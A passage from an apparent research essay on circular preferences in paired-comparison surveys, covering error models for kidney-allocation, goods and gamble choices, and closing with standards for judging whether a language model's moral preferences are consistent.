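If all three error rates equal e, the probability of a cycle simplifies to e(1 − e), half the reversal rate of 2e(1 − e). If Omar slips one time in ten, he will reverse 18% of his answers on a retest and produce cycles in 9% of triads. He makes at least one slip in 27% of triads, so two-thirds of the triads with a slip still look consistent. When e is 50%, the formula gives the 25% expected from guessing.

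In practice, the three error rates will differ. A and C are at opposite ends of Omar's ranking, so he should usually find them the easiest to tell apart. Suppose he judges them at least as reliably as he judges each of the neighbouring pairs. As long as he's right more often than not, the chance of a circle rises with e₃, so the worst case is for e₃ to equal the smaller of e₁ and e₂. If we call that smaller rate m, the formula becomes

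(1 − m)(1 − e₂)m + m·e₂(1 − m) = m(1 − m),

taking e₁ as the smaller one. The larger error rate drops out. Half the smaller of the two neighbouring pairs' reversal rates is therefore an upper bound on the share of circles that error can produce. If Omar reverses 21% of his answers to one neighbouring pair and 18% of his answers to the other, error can make at most 9% of his answers to that triad circular.

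### A prediction from the kidney surveys

On the controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, 12–14% of people's answers went against their usual choice. An error rate of 14% on all three pairs would make 12% of triads circular. This estimate is slightly too high because people are not all equally unreliable. Halving the 21% reversal rate on the least stable pair gives a lower estimate of between 10% and 11% of triads.

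Thurstone's model predicts far fewer circles. An error rate of 14% means that the average gap between neighbours is 1.08 times the standard deviation of the perceived gap. If the patients are evenly spaced, A and C are twice as far apart, and the error rate for that pair is only about 1.5%. The chance of a circle is then

0.86² × 0.015 + 0.14² × 0.985 ≈ 0.03.

So the same unreliability on close pairs produces cycles in 12% of triads if errors are just as common on pairs that are further apart, and in 3% if errors fall with distance as much as Thurstone's model implies. The lower figure is more realistic for most triads. People reversed only 1–2% of their answers to the easy kidney pairs, and Kingsley found that students made fewer inconsistent choices when the two options were further apart in value.

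How easy a choice is depends on more than the difference in value between the options. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes someone who is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. They always choose Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but they're still torn between Paris and Rome plus a dollar.

The same could happen with kidney patients. Suppose patients A and B are identical except that A would gain 21 years and B 20, and both are nearly tied with patient C. A respondent might get A against B wrong 1% of the time and each of the other two pairs wrong 45% of the time. The formula then gives circles in 25% of triads, the same rate as guessing. The upper bound doesn't apply, because A against C is much harder than A against B. A survey built from small variations on a few cases could contain many triads like this.

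We can't use the kidney surveys to test which prediction is right. The six repeated pairs in Study Two involve 12 different patients, so no three of the pairs form a triad.

### Why "any circle" is a poor measure

If 3% of triads are circular, a respondent who compares ten options will have about four circular triads out of 120. At 12%, they will have about 14. Most respondents will have at least one at either rate, so reporting that most people were intransitive "at least once" gives us very little information.

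The 3% figure applies to three close neighbours, so respondents would average four circles only if all ten options were fairly close in value. If the ten are evenly spaced, with 14% errors between neighbours, only eight of the 120 triads consist of three adjacent options. Respondents would then average about 0.3 circles each, and about one in five would have at least one.

Careless slips that are equally likely on easy and hard pairs have a much bigger effect on the number of cycles. If someone ranks ten patients and then reverses the choice between the first and second, the answers still fit a ranking. If they instead reverse the choice between the first and last, each of the eight patients in between forms a three-way cycle with those two. In general, reversing the choice between options k places apart creates k − 1 three-way cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in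 *Transitivity of Preferences* with two examples using 102 numbered shapes. Reversing one choice creates one such cycle in the first example and 100 in the other.

If very careful respondents have a 1% chance of error on every pair, about 30% of them will have at least one preference cycle in a survey with ten options, and those who do will have four on average. With 20 options, about 82% will have at least one. A researcher comparing the two surveys might think that the second group was much less rational, when the only difference was the number of questions.

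Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, pointed out that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads. He instead counted the fewest choices someone would have to reverse to get a consistent ranking, which is one in both of the examples with 102 shapes. His measure still misses slips between options that are next to each other in the ranking, and it's hard to compute when there are many options.

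Errors alone can make circles run more often in one direction than the other, although some researchers have assumed that errors produce both directions equally often and that a surplus of one must reflect a real preference. If someone truly ranks A above B above C and errs 14% of the time on every pair, 86% of the circles run A over B, B over C, C over A, because that direction takes only one error and the opposite takes two. With Thurstone's spacing, an error on A against C is so rare that 63% of the circles run the other way. Equal frequencies don't rule out real circular preferences either, because someone may truly hold one on some days and its opposite on others.

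### Majorities of repeated answers

Weak stochastic transitivity is a test applied to a person's repeated answers to each pair. Someone who picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time should also pick A over C at least half the time. Ruth fails because she always picks C over A. Omar passes as long as the researcher repeats the questions often enough to outweigh his slips.

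People whose preferences are never circular can still make choices that look circular when tallied. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a doctoral student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and each time lets her choose between two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over the weeks, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so Jim begins to doubt her rationality.

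She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching. Her order is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. These same three rankings can produce circular majorities in a group of consistent students, but here one person holds all three on different days. She fails the test, although her preferences form a consistent ranking on any given day.

A respondent choosing who gets a kidney could do the same by caring most about waiting time in one session, dependents in the next and working hours in the third. Near-ties can also produce cycles. If someone values all three patients equally, the majority of any odd number of answers is still a coin toss, so a quarter of triads will produce a majority cycle no matter how often the researcher repeats the questions.

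### The triangle inequality

A second test allows a person's ranking to change. Suppose someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%. Each preference is missing on 10% of occasions, so both must hold together on at least 80%. Whenever both hold, a consistent ranking also puts A above C, so the person must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Writing p(A,B) for the share of occasions on which they pick A over B, the general rule is

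p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality, which researchers have to check for every labelling of the three options. For Jim's adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she just satisfies it.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. He passes the majority test, since he picks A over C more often than not. But his sum is 1.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce. They conclude that Jim should question this adviser's rationality rather than hers.

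That conclusion assumes that he never makes mistakes. Birnbaum gets the same three percentages from someone who always ranks the options A, B, C but errs 10% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 30% on A against C. For someone with a single ranking, the sum equals 1 − e₁ − e₂ + e₃, where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates on the neighbouring pairs and e₃ is the error rate on A against C. Errors therefore break the triangle inequality only if e₃ exceeds e₁ + e₂. This shouldn't happen when the most distant options are the easiest to compare, but it could happen with near-identical patients like the two who would gain 21 and 20 years.

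People with circular preferences can also pass a test of transitivity. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes an imaginary respondent whose preferences are circular every time, in one direction on 66 occasions and in the other on 34. The table shows this respondent alongside some of the others.

| Respondent | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks A over C | Majority test | Triangle inequality |
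|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, always circular | 100% | 100% | 0% | Fails | Fails |
| One ranking, 10% errors on every pair | 90% | 90% | 90% | Passes | Passes |
| ABC, BCA and CAB in equal parts | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Passes |
| Two opposite circles, 66% and 34% | 66% | 66% | 34% | Fails | Passes |
| Two opposite circles and ABC, in equal parts | 67% | 67% | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| One ranking, errors of 10%, 10% and 30% | 90% | 90% | 70% | Passes | Fails |

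The respondent who is never circular and the one who is always circular have almost identical percentages (third and fourth rows), so no test that uses only these percentages can distinguish them. A researcher also needs to know which answers each respondent gave together.

### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's true-and-error model requires the researcher to ask about each pair at least twice in the same session, mixed in among other questions. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a session but may change between sessions. Any reversal within a session is therefore an error, and the researcher can work out each pair's error rate, e, from its reversal rate, 2e(1 − e).

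Repeating the questions helps because a circle produced by error seldom comes up twice. Suppose everyone has an error rate of 10% on all three pairs. Omar, with his consistent ranking, produces a circle 9% of the time, while someone with Ruth's preferences does so 73% of the time, about eight times as often. Omar produces the same circle twice in a session less than 1% of the time, compared with 53% for someone with Ruth's preferences, a difference of about 80 times.

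Three pairs have eight possible answer patterns, so two rounds give 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. The researcher counts how often each combination occurs, then finds the three error rates and the shares of the eight true patterns that best reproduce the counts. Next, the researcher sets the shares of the two circular patterns to zero and fits the model again. If the fit gets much worse, error and changing rankings can't explain all the circles. Jim's adviser would pass this test, because on each day she would give the same consistent ranking twice.

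The data can come from many sessions with one person or from one session with many people. With many people, the shares describe how many hold each pattern, and everyone is assumed to have the same error rate on a given pair. That is a strong simplification, because some people are much less reliable than others. Of 327 people who chose between gambles in one of Birnbaum's studies, 183 reversed at most one of ten repeated choices. Among the other 144, error rates ran from 9% to 32%, depending on the pair.

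Repeats in different sessions are a poor substitute for repeats within one session. In Birnbaum's 2021 study, which also used gambles, people reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session and 18.1% between sessions. Treating the second figure as pure error would raise the predicted share of cycles from about 7% to 9%, assuming equal error rates across choices, and some real circular preferences could then be mistaken for noise. The kidney surveys' figures have the same weakness because they combine answers from up to ten sessions.

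Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, suggest a simpler use of repetition, developed while helping to choose treatments for cancer of the larynx. Their procedure gives priority to a person's steadier preferences over the less steady ones until a ranking emerges. If answers that never vary form a cycle, the procedure stops, and they recommend looking at the data again. Such a cycle is less convincing when the choices are harder. If someone picks their true preference 80% of the time, three identical answers are 64 times as likely to match it as to contradict it. At 60%, they are 3.4 times as likely.

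Regenwetter and colleagues object to treating variation as error when people pick each option nearly half the time. It does seem odd to say that Grace is wrong in 43% of her answers about two patients she values almost equally. Birnbaum replies that "error" covers misjudging and misremembering as well as pressing the wrong button. In his example, someone lifts two gold coins, weighing 100 and 105 grams, and wants the heavier one. They will pick the lighter coin about a fifth of the time, but nobody would say that they prefer less gold. This reasoning works well for coins because they have a true weight, but it is less convincing for Daniel, who has no view on how much waiting time makes up for a year of life and so may have no true preference that his answers could misreport.

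### When errors aren't independent

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that errors are independent. Someone like Jim's adviser moves among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, none of which is circular. If each order lasts for a whole session, she'll never produce a circle within one. If she draws a new order at random before every choice, she'll produce the circle A over B, B over C, C over A in 29.6% of triads and the opposite circle in another 3.7%. The total, 33%, is higher than a guesser's.

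The same applies to noise in Thurstone's model. The 3% prediction assumes that Grace forms a new impression of each patient's value every time she sees them. If her impressions last for the whole session, her answers will follow a single ranking and contain no cycles, even if she reverses many of them in the next session.

Correlated errors can also create extra cycles. Suppose Grace is tired for 14% of a session. While tired, she still gets the wide gaps right but decides close calls by a minor feature that happens to favour the wrong patient. Her errors on A against B and B against C occur together, so 14% of her triads are circular instead of 3%. She is using a rule much like Ruth's while tired, so it's debatable whether these errors count as noise.

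Birnbaum tested the assumption on answers from the 327 people who chose between gambles, and the model fitted all ten repeated pairs. This is a weak test because, with a single pair asked twice, the model's only testable prediction is that people switch from A to B as often as from B to A. The version with three pairs makes many more predictions, and it fitted the answers of 19 of the 22 people in his 2021 study.

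He also cites simulations in which errors were related or preferences changed during a session. The statistical test correctly rejected the model, and the comparison of circular with consistent preferences still gave the right answer. But the fit can't reveal every kind of dependence. Suppose Omar slips 10% of the time on each pair, and half the time he repeats the answer he gave when he first saw the pair. His reversal rate falls from 18% to 9%, so the model estimates his error rate at just under 5%. It counts his repeated slips as true preferences and estimates that he holds circular preferences about 5% of the time, though he never does. The model fits his answers perfectly, because repeating slips produces the same answer patterns as changing his mind between sessions.

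Researchers can make people less likely to recognize a repeated pair by swapping the patients' positions, as the kidney surveys did, and by separating the repeats with many other pairs. They could also show people some pairs at the end and ask which ones they remember seeing twice. If people reverse their choices much less often on the pairs they remember than on equally close pairs they don't, the estimated error rates are probably too low.

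## How much human intransitivity remains after noise is removed

If an inconsistent choice was a slip, most people should correct it when they see the same question again. Peterson and Brown tested this in their survey of goods and sums of money. After each student's 155 choices, the program repeated every choice that conflicted with the student's overall ranking, along with ten that didn't. According to Kingsley, the students didn't know the repeats had begun. The U.S. Forest Service describes the same check in its paired-comparison program, which picks the ten consistent pairs at random, mixes them with the inconsistent ones and doesn't signal where the repeats start.

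On the retest, students switched 61% of the 3,688 choices that the method had flagged as inconsistent, but only 8.9% of the 3,270 consistent ones.

| Type of choice | Flagged as inconsistent | Flagged choices switched | Consistent choices switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good or public good | 7.5% | 59% | 10% |
| Public good or money | 6.9% | 65% | 9% |
| Private good or private good | 7.8% | 62% | 11% |
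| Private good or money | 6.4% | 56% | 8% |
| Public good or private good | 9.5% | 61% | 9% |
| All choices | 7.3% | 61% | 9% |

Peterson and Brown concluded that their data support transitivity. But the contrast between switching rates of 61% and 9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the method picks out answers that disagree with a person's other answers, and such answers are likely to change on a retest for that reason alone. A better test is to compare the 61% with the switching rate that noise would produce.

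### Is 61% what noise predicts?

Some flagged choices are correct. An error on one pair changes how many comparisons each of its options has won, which can cause a correct choice on another pair to be flagged. In simulations that Kingsley cites, about 72% of flagged choices were errors.

Suppose that students correct an error 91% of the time on the retest, and switch a correct choice 9% of the time. Noise alone would then produce a switching rate of

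0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.09 = 0.68.

The actual rate, 61%, is a little lower. Near-ties could easily explain the difference, because errors are most common on close pairs, and students who erred on a close pair once may well do so again. If q is the error rate when students see the flagged pairs again, the predicted rate is 0.72(1 − q) + 0.28q, which equals 61% when q is about 25%. That error rate is high, but not absurd for pairs that are mostly close.

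Real circular preferences could also explain the difference. Someone with Ruth's preferences meant the flagged choice, so she should repeat it about 91% of the time and reverse it about 9%. If a share f of the flagged choices were like hers and the rest followed the 68% prediction, then 0.68(1 − f) + 0.09f = 0.61, which makes f about 12%. That would be roughly 440 choices, or just under 1% of all the choices in the survey.

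This estimate depends heavily on the simulations, which assumed normally distributed noise. f would be zero if 64% of the flags that noise produces were true errors, and about 25% if 85% were. The retest results fit noise well, but they can't rule out a modest share of real circles.

Of every 100 flagged choices, students kept 39. Under the assumptions behind the 68% figure, about 25 of these were correct choices that the method had wrongly flagged, and six or seven were errors that students happened to make twice. That leaves about seven to explain. Some students may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, and some may have had preferences like Ruth's. Others may have changed their minds late in the survey, so their last few choices conflicted with a ranking based mostly on their old views.

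A single retest can't separate these. Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal (2006) similarly note in *Testing preference axioms in discrete choice experiments* that repeating a question once can't distinguish learning from measurement error. A circle involves three choices, but the program usually asked again about only the flagged one. If Ruth kept her choice of C over A, we still wouldn't know whether she would repeat her choices of A over B and B over C.

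Kingsley's two regressions on switching deserve little weight, because the published coefficients are hard to reconcile with how often students actually switched. Under noise, a flagged choice between options that are far apart in a student's ranking is probably a blunder, so students should be especially likely to switch it. Kingsley reports that they were less likely to. But if he entered wider gaps as larger positive numbers, his coefficients imply at most a 52% chance of switching any flagged choice, and students actually switched 61%. The figures would fit if he had subtracted the rejected option's score from the chosen option's, which makes the gap negative for flagged choices. The result would then reverse and support noise. However, this reading doesn't fix the matching regression for consistent choices, where the coefficients imply at most a 6% chance of switching and the actual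 rate was 9%.

The retest also puts the reversal rate for the whole survey at about 12.7%, assuming students would have switched 8.9% of all their unflagged choices in addition to the 2,256 flagged ones they did switch. That implies an average error rate of at least 7%. The method flagged 7.3% of choices, so the noise in students' answers seems large enough to account for most or all of the flags.

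The U.S. Forest Service's *multiple good valuation* page offers two versions of data linked to this study, one of which replaces the flagged choices that students switched. That version will make students look too consistent, because nobody asked them again about the other 43,700 or so consistent choices, and they would presumably have switched about 3,900 of those.

### Circular choices between gambles

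Most research on whether circular preferences are real uses gambles instead of goods or patients. The best-known study is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Eight of 18 student volunteers chose between five gambles, seeing each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. Tversky was looking for people who use a rule like Ruth's and ignore small differences on one feature, and he concluded that some of the students chose in circles.

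Regenwetter and colleagues think that this conclusion rests on bad statistics. They point out that when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test, only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Few researchers seem to have noticed. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. (A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 came out in Tversky's favour again, though they have reservations about the models it compared.)

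They also applied their own test, based on the triangle inequality, to 107 sets of group data from earlier studies. The choice percentages violated the inequality in 12 sets, but significantly in only four. Chance alone could produce about four significant violations in 107 tests at the 5% level. They give this result little weight because some of the studies showed related pairs in a row or let people go back and change their answers. Birnbaum lists a 2014 paper by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober among the reviews that found the reported violations unimpressive and possibly due to error.

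Butler and Pogrebna (2018) made the strongest attempt to produce real circles. In their design, as Birnbaum describes it, each gamble has three equally likely prizes. In one set, gamble X pays £15, £15 or £3, gamble Y always pays £10, and gamble Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If the gambles are independent, X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle every time.

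The same thing can happen with kidney patients. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years, has waited five and has one dependent. Patient B would gain 15 years, has waited three and has three dependents. Patient C would gain 10 years, has waited seven and has two dependents. A beats B on years gained and waiting time, B beats C on years gained and dependents, and C beats A on waiting time and dependents. A respondent who picks whichever patient is ahead on more features will choose A over B, B over C and C over A without making any mistakes.

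Birnbaum distinguishes between models in which people first work out the value of each option and models in which they first compare the options feature by feature. Only the second kind can produce circular preferences. Surveys that list two patients' features side by side may well encourage feature-by-feature comparison.

Butler and Pogrebna had 100 people choose between gambles from 11 sets of three, presenting each choice twice. Birnbaum reanalysed the answers with his true-and-error model and estimated that 11% of preference patterns were circular in the direction the rule predicts and about 18% in the opposite direction. The evidence for circular preferences was statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. Birnbaum calls it modest, but the combined figure of about 29% is far more than the few per cent at most that we might suspect from Peterson and Brown's data.

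Regenwetter and colleagues' test could not have detected circles in these proportions. Take the three choices that make up one of the two circles, X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Anyone with a consistent ranking makes either one or two of them. Someone with that circular preference makes all three, and someone with the opposite one makes none. The triangle inequality requires the average to lie between one and two. If 11% of people make all three, 18% make none and the other 71% have rankings, the average is between

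0.11 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 = 1.04 and 0.11 × 3 + 0.71 × 2 = 1.75.

It therefore stays within the limits whatever rankings those 71% hold, even with unlimited data and no errors. This makes a clean result on 107 sets of group data much less reassuring.

Group data also can't show whether a few people are always circular or many people are sometimes circular. To find out, Birnbaum (2021) gave gambles of the same design to 22 people over 30 sessions, so each person faced every choice 60 times. Most participants' answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. With one test per person at the 5% level, we'd expect about one such result by chance.

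Seven out of 22 is 32%, but with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be from 16% to 53%. We also shouldn't expect the same share in an ordinary survey, because the researchers chose these gambles to produce circular choices.

### Why the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an intransitive person. Suppose someone holds a consistent ranking in four sessions out of five and a circular preference in the fifth. Birnbaum would call this person intransitive, because his definition of transitivity allows no circular preferences. A test based on percentages would probably classify them as transitive, because the four consistent sessions would outweigh the fifth. All seven of Birnbaum's intransitive participants could be like this, so his results are compatible with the finding that people are usually transitive.

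The two sides also make different assumptions about why answers vary. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people never make errors but keep changing their rankings, and that each answer is drawn independently of the others. Birnbaum assumes that preferences stay the same throughout a session and that answers vary because people make errors.

His data are evidence against the assumption that answers are independent. If they were independent, people would reverse their choices equally often between neighbouring and distant sessions. For 21 of the 22 participants, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew, and the trend was significant for 15. He also found evidence that 14 participants' true preferences had changed during the study.

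Birnbaum's assumptions may also fail because his participants saw the same choices 60 times. They may have recognised some of them and repeated earlier slips, which his model would count as real preferences. This seems unlikely to explain all seven cases, but nobody can tell without knowing what the participants remembered.

Regenwetter and colleagues want evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before calling anyone intransitive, because nearly every theory of choice depends on transitivity. They add that forced choice can create false violations of transitivity, since people must pick an option even when they have no preference.

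Hougaard and colleagues propose a test with the same cautious default. It accepts transitivity for any three options unless all three choice percentages differ significantly from 50% and also form a cycle. If a pair is shown ten times, a person must give the same answer at least nine times to meet the usual 5% standard, and if it is shown only twice, even two identical answers are not enough. A survey with ten options has 45 pairs, and correcting for that many tests raises the requirement to at least 18 identical answers out of 20.

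This keeps people with near-ties from being wrongly labelled intransitive, but it also means that the test passes anyone whose preferences form a circle but who wavers on one of its pairs. Ruth would fail if the researcher asked her often enough, but someone who used her rule and sometimes misread the waiting times might pass. When researchers report that they couldn't reject transitivity, it's worth checking whether their test could have rejected it for someone whose preferences really were circular.

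Response times can also separate real circular preferences from noise. *Time Will Tell* uses a person's fast answers to work out which of two options they value more on average. If the method puts A above B, B above C and C above A for the same person, no fixed set of values could explain the answers, however oddly the noise behaves. Alós-Ferrer and Fehr, who helped develop the method, and Garagnani have argued that a real share of circular choices remains after noise is removed. But shortcuts can mislead this method, as noted earlier.

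### Is inconsistency a personal trait?

If only some people have circular preferences, or only some are careless, we might expect the same people to be inconsistent each time they are tested. The evidence for this is mixed.

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, used a task closer to a moral choice than gambles are. Participants divided money between themselves and their best friend, at exchange rates that varied between choices. In the larger of the first two studies, 43% of the 148 participants said they tried to share fairly, and 29% said they tried to maximize the total.

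The team gave each person two consistency scores. The first was the size of the largest subset of their choices that fits a stable set of preferences. It resembles Slater's measure, which counts the fewest choices a person would have to reverse to be consistent. The second estimated how much money their inconsistent choices had wasted.

They then asked how much of the variation in these scores came from lasting differences between people. They measured this with the intraclass correlation,

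ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

By the standard they used, a value below 0.5 is poor and one between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate. When the 148 people repeated the task in the same format, the values ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, depending on the format and the score. Between different formats, such as sliders and diagrams, the values ranged from 0.28 to 0.41. The team also reanalysed five published datasets and found values from 0.16 to 0.69.

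Increasing the number of choices per format from 20 in the first study to 40 in the second didn't improve test-retest reliability much. The average rose from 0.45 to 0.48 for the wasted-money score and from 0.40 to 0.50 for the other score, while the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a rise to about 0.6 for both. However, the first study's figures are rough because it had only 53 participants.

Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to people being so alike, rather than to large measurement error. If true scores and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is 0.5. If the standard deviation of true scores is only 1 point, the ICC falls to 0.2, even though the test is just as precise. So a low ICC makes it hard to say which of two people is more consistent, but the group's average score could still be quite accurate.

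*Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, a 1977 study held by the University of Minnesota, provides contrary evidence. In the study, 276 high school students and 358 college students answered 190-pair questionnaires about food, mates and what people want from a job. The number of circular triads depended more on the respondent's characteristics than on whether particular options were hard to place, although some topics produced more circular triads than others.

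These findings conflict less than they seem to. With 190 pairs, a single careless answer comparing someone's highest- and lowest-ranked options can create 18 circles, so small differences in carelessness produce large differences in the number of circles. School and college students may also vary more in carefulness than paid online survey takers. An ICC of 0.5 is also consistent with a moderately strong trait.

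The Minnesota result doesn't show whether that trait is noise or circular preference, because someone who often misreads questions will produce many circles even with no circular preferences. Researchers would need to estimate each person's error rate from repeated pairs and check whether people still differ in their number of circles after accounting for those errors. If not, people differ in how carefully they answer, but any remaining differences may mean that some people really compare options in ways that lead to circles.

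### What we know about moral choices

A survey needs both repeated pairs and complete triads to measure excess cycles, the share of circular triads beyond what a respondent's own errors would produce. The moral surveys tend to have one or the other. The kidney surveys repeated six pairs many times, but no three of those pairs form a triad. Thurstone's students judged every possible pair of crimes, but only once.

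The closest candidate is *Judged seriousness of environmental losses* (Brown, Nannini and colleagues, 2002). It reports that most respondents' judgements were internally consistent, and that changing the mix of losses in the survey had little effect on them. People also judged a loss caused by humans to be more serious than an identical loss with a natural cause. This suggests that they considered blame as well as the amount of damage, as people do when judging crimes.

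But we can't estimate excess cycles from "internally consistent for most respondents" alone. We'd need to know how many cycles the other respondents produced and how often they reversed the same choices. *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison* (Brown and Peterson, 2009) assesses both the consistency and the test-retest reliability of people's choices in five studies, so this line of research does collect the right kind of data. An analysis that compared cycles with reversals for judgements of seriousness would be very useful.

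For now, the share of moral choices that are truly intransitive can only be inferred from other domains. Data on goods suggest that few inconsistencies in an ordinary survey need a circular preference to explain them, but data on gambles suggest that a substantial minority of people will make circular choices when the options tend to produce them.

The results for goods may carry over to moral surveys, since public goods such as a wildlife refuge or cleaner air involve public interest as well as private taste. Brown and colleagues found that people's choices about public goods were only slightly less reliable than their choices about private ones, and the table of retest results shows that students switched similar shares of both. The highest rate of flagged choices, 9.5%, came from comparisons between a public good and a private one. Moral surveys often ask people to compare different kinds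 of things, such as loyalty and fairness, so they might produce more inconsistency than surveys with similar options. It is unknown whether the extra inconsistency would be noise or real intransitivity.

The students' results may not carry over to choices between kidney patients. The students could price everything in dollars, which makes circular choices less likely, but patients have no price. A respondent who can't put two patients on a single scale may instead compare them feature by feature, which is how circular choices between gambles arise.

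A kidney survey could test this without adding questions. Each session of Keswani and colleagues' larger survey showed six pairs twice. If those pairs had formed two triads, with patients like the A, B and C above, the researchers could have seen who produced the same circle both times. If 404 people had consistent rankings but erred 10% of the time on every pair, only about three would produce the same circle twice in one session on any given triad. If 5% of the 404 had a real circular preference on that triad, the number would be about 13.

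## What human noise implies for judging a language model

Suppose a researcher gave the same triads of kidney patients to people and to a language model, twice each. She could measure how often the people and the model reversed their choices and how often their choices formed a circle, but she would still have to decide how consistent the model should be. There are at least three defensible standards, and a model can meet one but fail another.

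### Three standards

The simplest standard is a raw one, under which the model should produce circles no more often than people do on the same questions. The people and the model each need to take the survey only once, and for some uses the raw rate is what matters. If a hospital replaces a panel's choices with a model's, a contradiction affects patients the same way whether it came from a slip or a settled view.

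The main objection is that respondents as different as Ruth and Omar can have equal rates. A model with Ruth's preferences on 5% of triads would match a group of people like Omar who reach 5% through slips. Published human rates are also hard to reuse, because they depend on the number of options and how close together they are. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people who compared ways of dividing a budget made no circular choices (91%, with an interval of 81% to 95%), but we shouldn't expect the same figure from a kidney survey with 190 pairs. Giving people and the model identical pairs solves that problem, but still doesn't distinguish respondents like Ruth from those like Omar.

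A noise-adjusted standard compares the circles that remain in people's and the model's answers after allowing for each side's own errors. It therefore compares their underlying preferences, which is what most people have in mind when they call a model incoherent. However, it can be too lenient on noisy models. A model that chooses at random for every pair produces circles in 25% of triads, but it also reverses half its answers when asked again, so noise accounts for all its circles and it passes. Reporting the reversal rate alongside the number of circles beyond what noise explains fixes this, because the random model then fails for being unreliable.

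There are reasons to hold a model to a stricter standard than people. We forgive people's slips partly because they get tired, and because asking them again costs money and they may remember their earlier answer. A researcher can ask a model the same question 20 times, in separate conversations with no shared memory, and take the majority answer. In something close to a fatigue test, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) put its questions after long records of software engineering work, and GPT-4o's preferences barely changed. One model may also serve thousands of users, so its mistakes can do more damage than one careless respondent's.

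But some human inconsistency comes from near-indifference rather than carelessness. Grace changes her answer because she values the two patients almost equally, and repeating the question won't give a model a preference it doesn't have. If we require identical answers to near-ties, a model can comply by considering only years gained, which would make it perfectly consistent but worse at the job. Wasson and colleagues also cite an argument that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments instead of one. A defender of the strict standard can answer both objections by applying it only to clear pairs and letting the model declare a tie on the rest. People reversed only 1–2% of their answers to the easy kidney pairs, so it seems reasonable to expect a model to be at least as consistent on clear pairs.

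The noise-adjusted standard is necessary for claiming that a model's moral preferences are less coherent than a person's. Someone deciding whether to let a model allocate kidneys has good reason to apply the strict standard as well.

### What counts as a reversal

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The temperature setting controls how it picks among them. At temperature 1, it picks each token with its assigned probability. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, so an identical prompt should return the same answer every time.

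Suppose a model gives patient A a probability of 51% and patient B 49%. At temperature 0 it should pick A every time, just as it would if A's probability were 99%. Researchers therefore learn almost nothing about how firm the preference is from perfect agreement on identical prompts. They learn more by swapping the order of the options, rewording the case, or sampling several answers at a higher temperature.

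Swapping the patients and shuffling their features matches what the kidney surveys did with people. Rewording has only a loose human counterpart: the researchers who repeated sacrificial dilemmas changed the characters' names between waves. The kidney surveys kept their wording fixed, so the 20% reversal rate on controversial pairs doesn't include any effect of wording.

Sampling an identical prompt several times has no human counterpart, because researchers can't erase a person's memory of a question before asking it again. If the developer reveals the model's probabilities, researchers can skip the sampling and calculate the reversal rate as 2e(1 − e), where e is the probability of the less likely answer.

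These repeats can give very different reversal rates for the same pair. Suppose a model picks patient A 95% of the time when A comes first, but only 15% of the time when A comes second. If we sample repeatedly without changing the order, the model reverses its answer 9.5% of the time with A first and 25.5% of the time with A second. If we compare one answer from each order, it reverses 81.5% of the time. The kidney surveys assigned positions at random, so two showings of a pair had the same order about half the time. The comparable rate for the model is therefore about 49.5%, halfway between the average same-order rate (17.5%) and the swapped-order rate.

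A strong bias towards the option listed first or second can also make a model look consistent. Suppose a survey always lists A before B, B before C, and A before C. A model that always picks the option listed first will rank them A, B, C. If we swap the order within every pair, it will rank them C, B, A. Neither set of answers is circular, even though the model reversed every choice.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret some order effects as expressions of indifference. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". It picked $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. This resembles the test for telling Grace from Daniel, but the dollar amounts were too far apart to show an exact tie. If GPT-4o would also have picked "A" at $3,300, it would look more like Daniel, who has no view on how the two options compare.

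Their other evidence that the pull towards "A" expresses indifference is that a model of fixed values fits the answers better after averaging over both orders. Averaging would remove the pull whatever caused it, so the better fit doesn't show indifference. Either way, averaging is sensible when estimating what a language model values, but researchers should measure reversals first.

### One circle rate, two reversal rates

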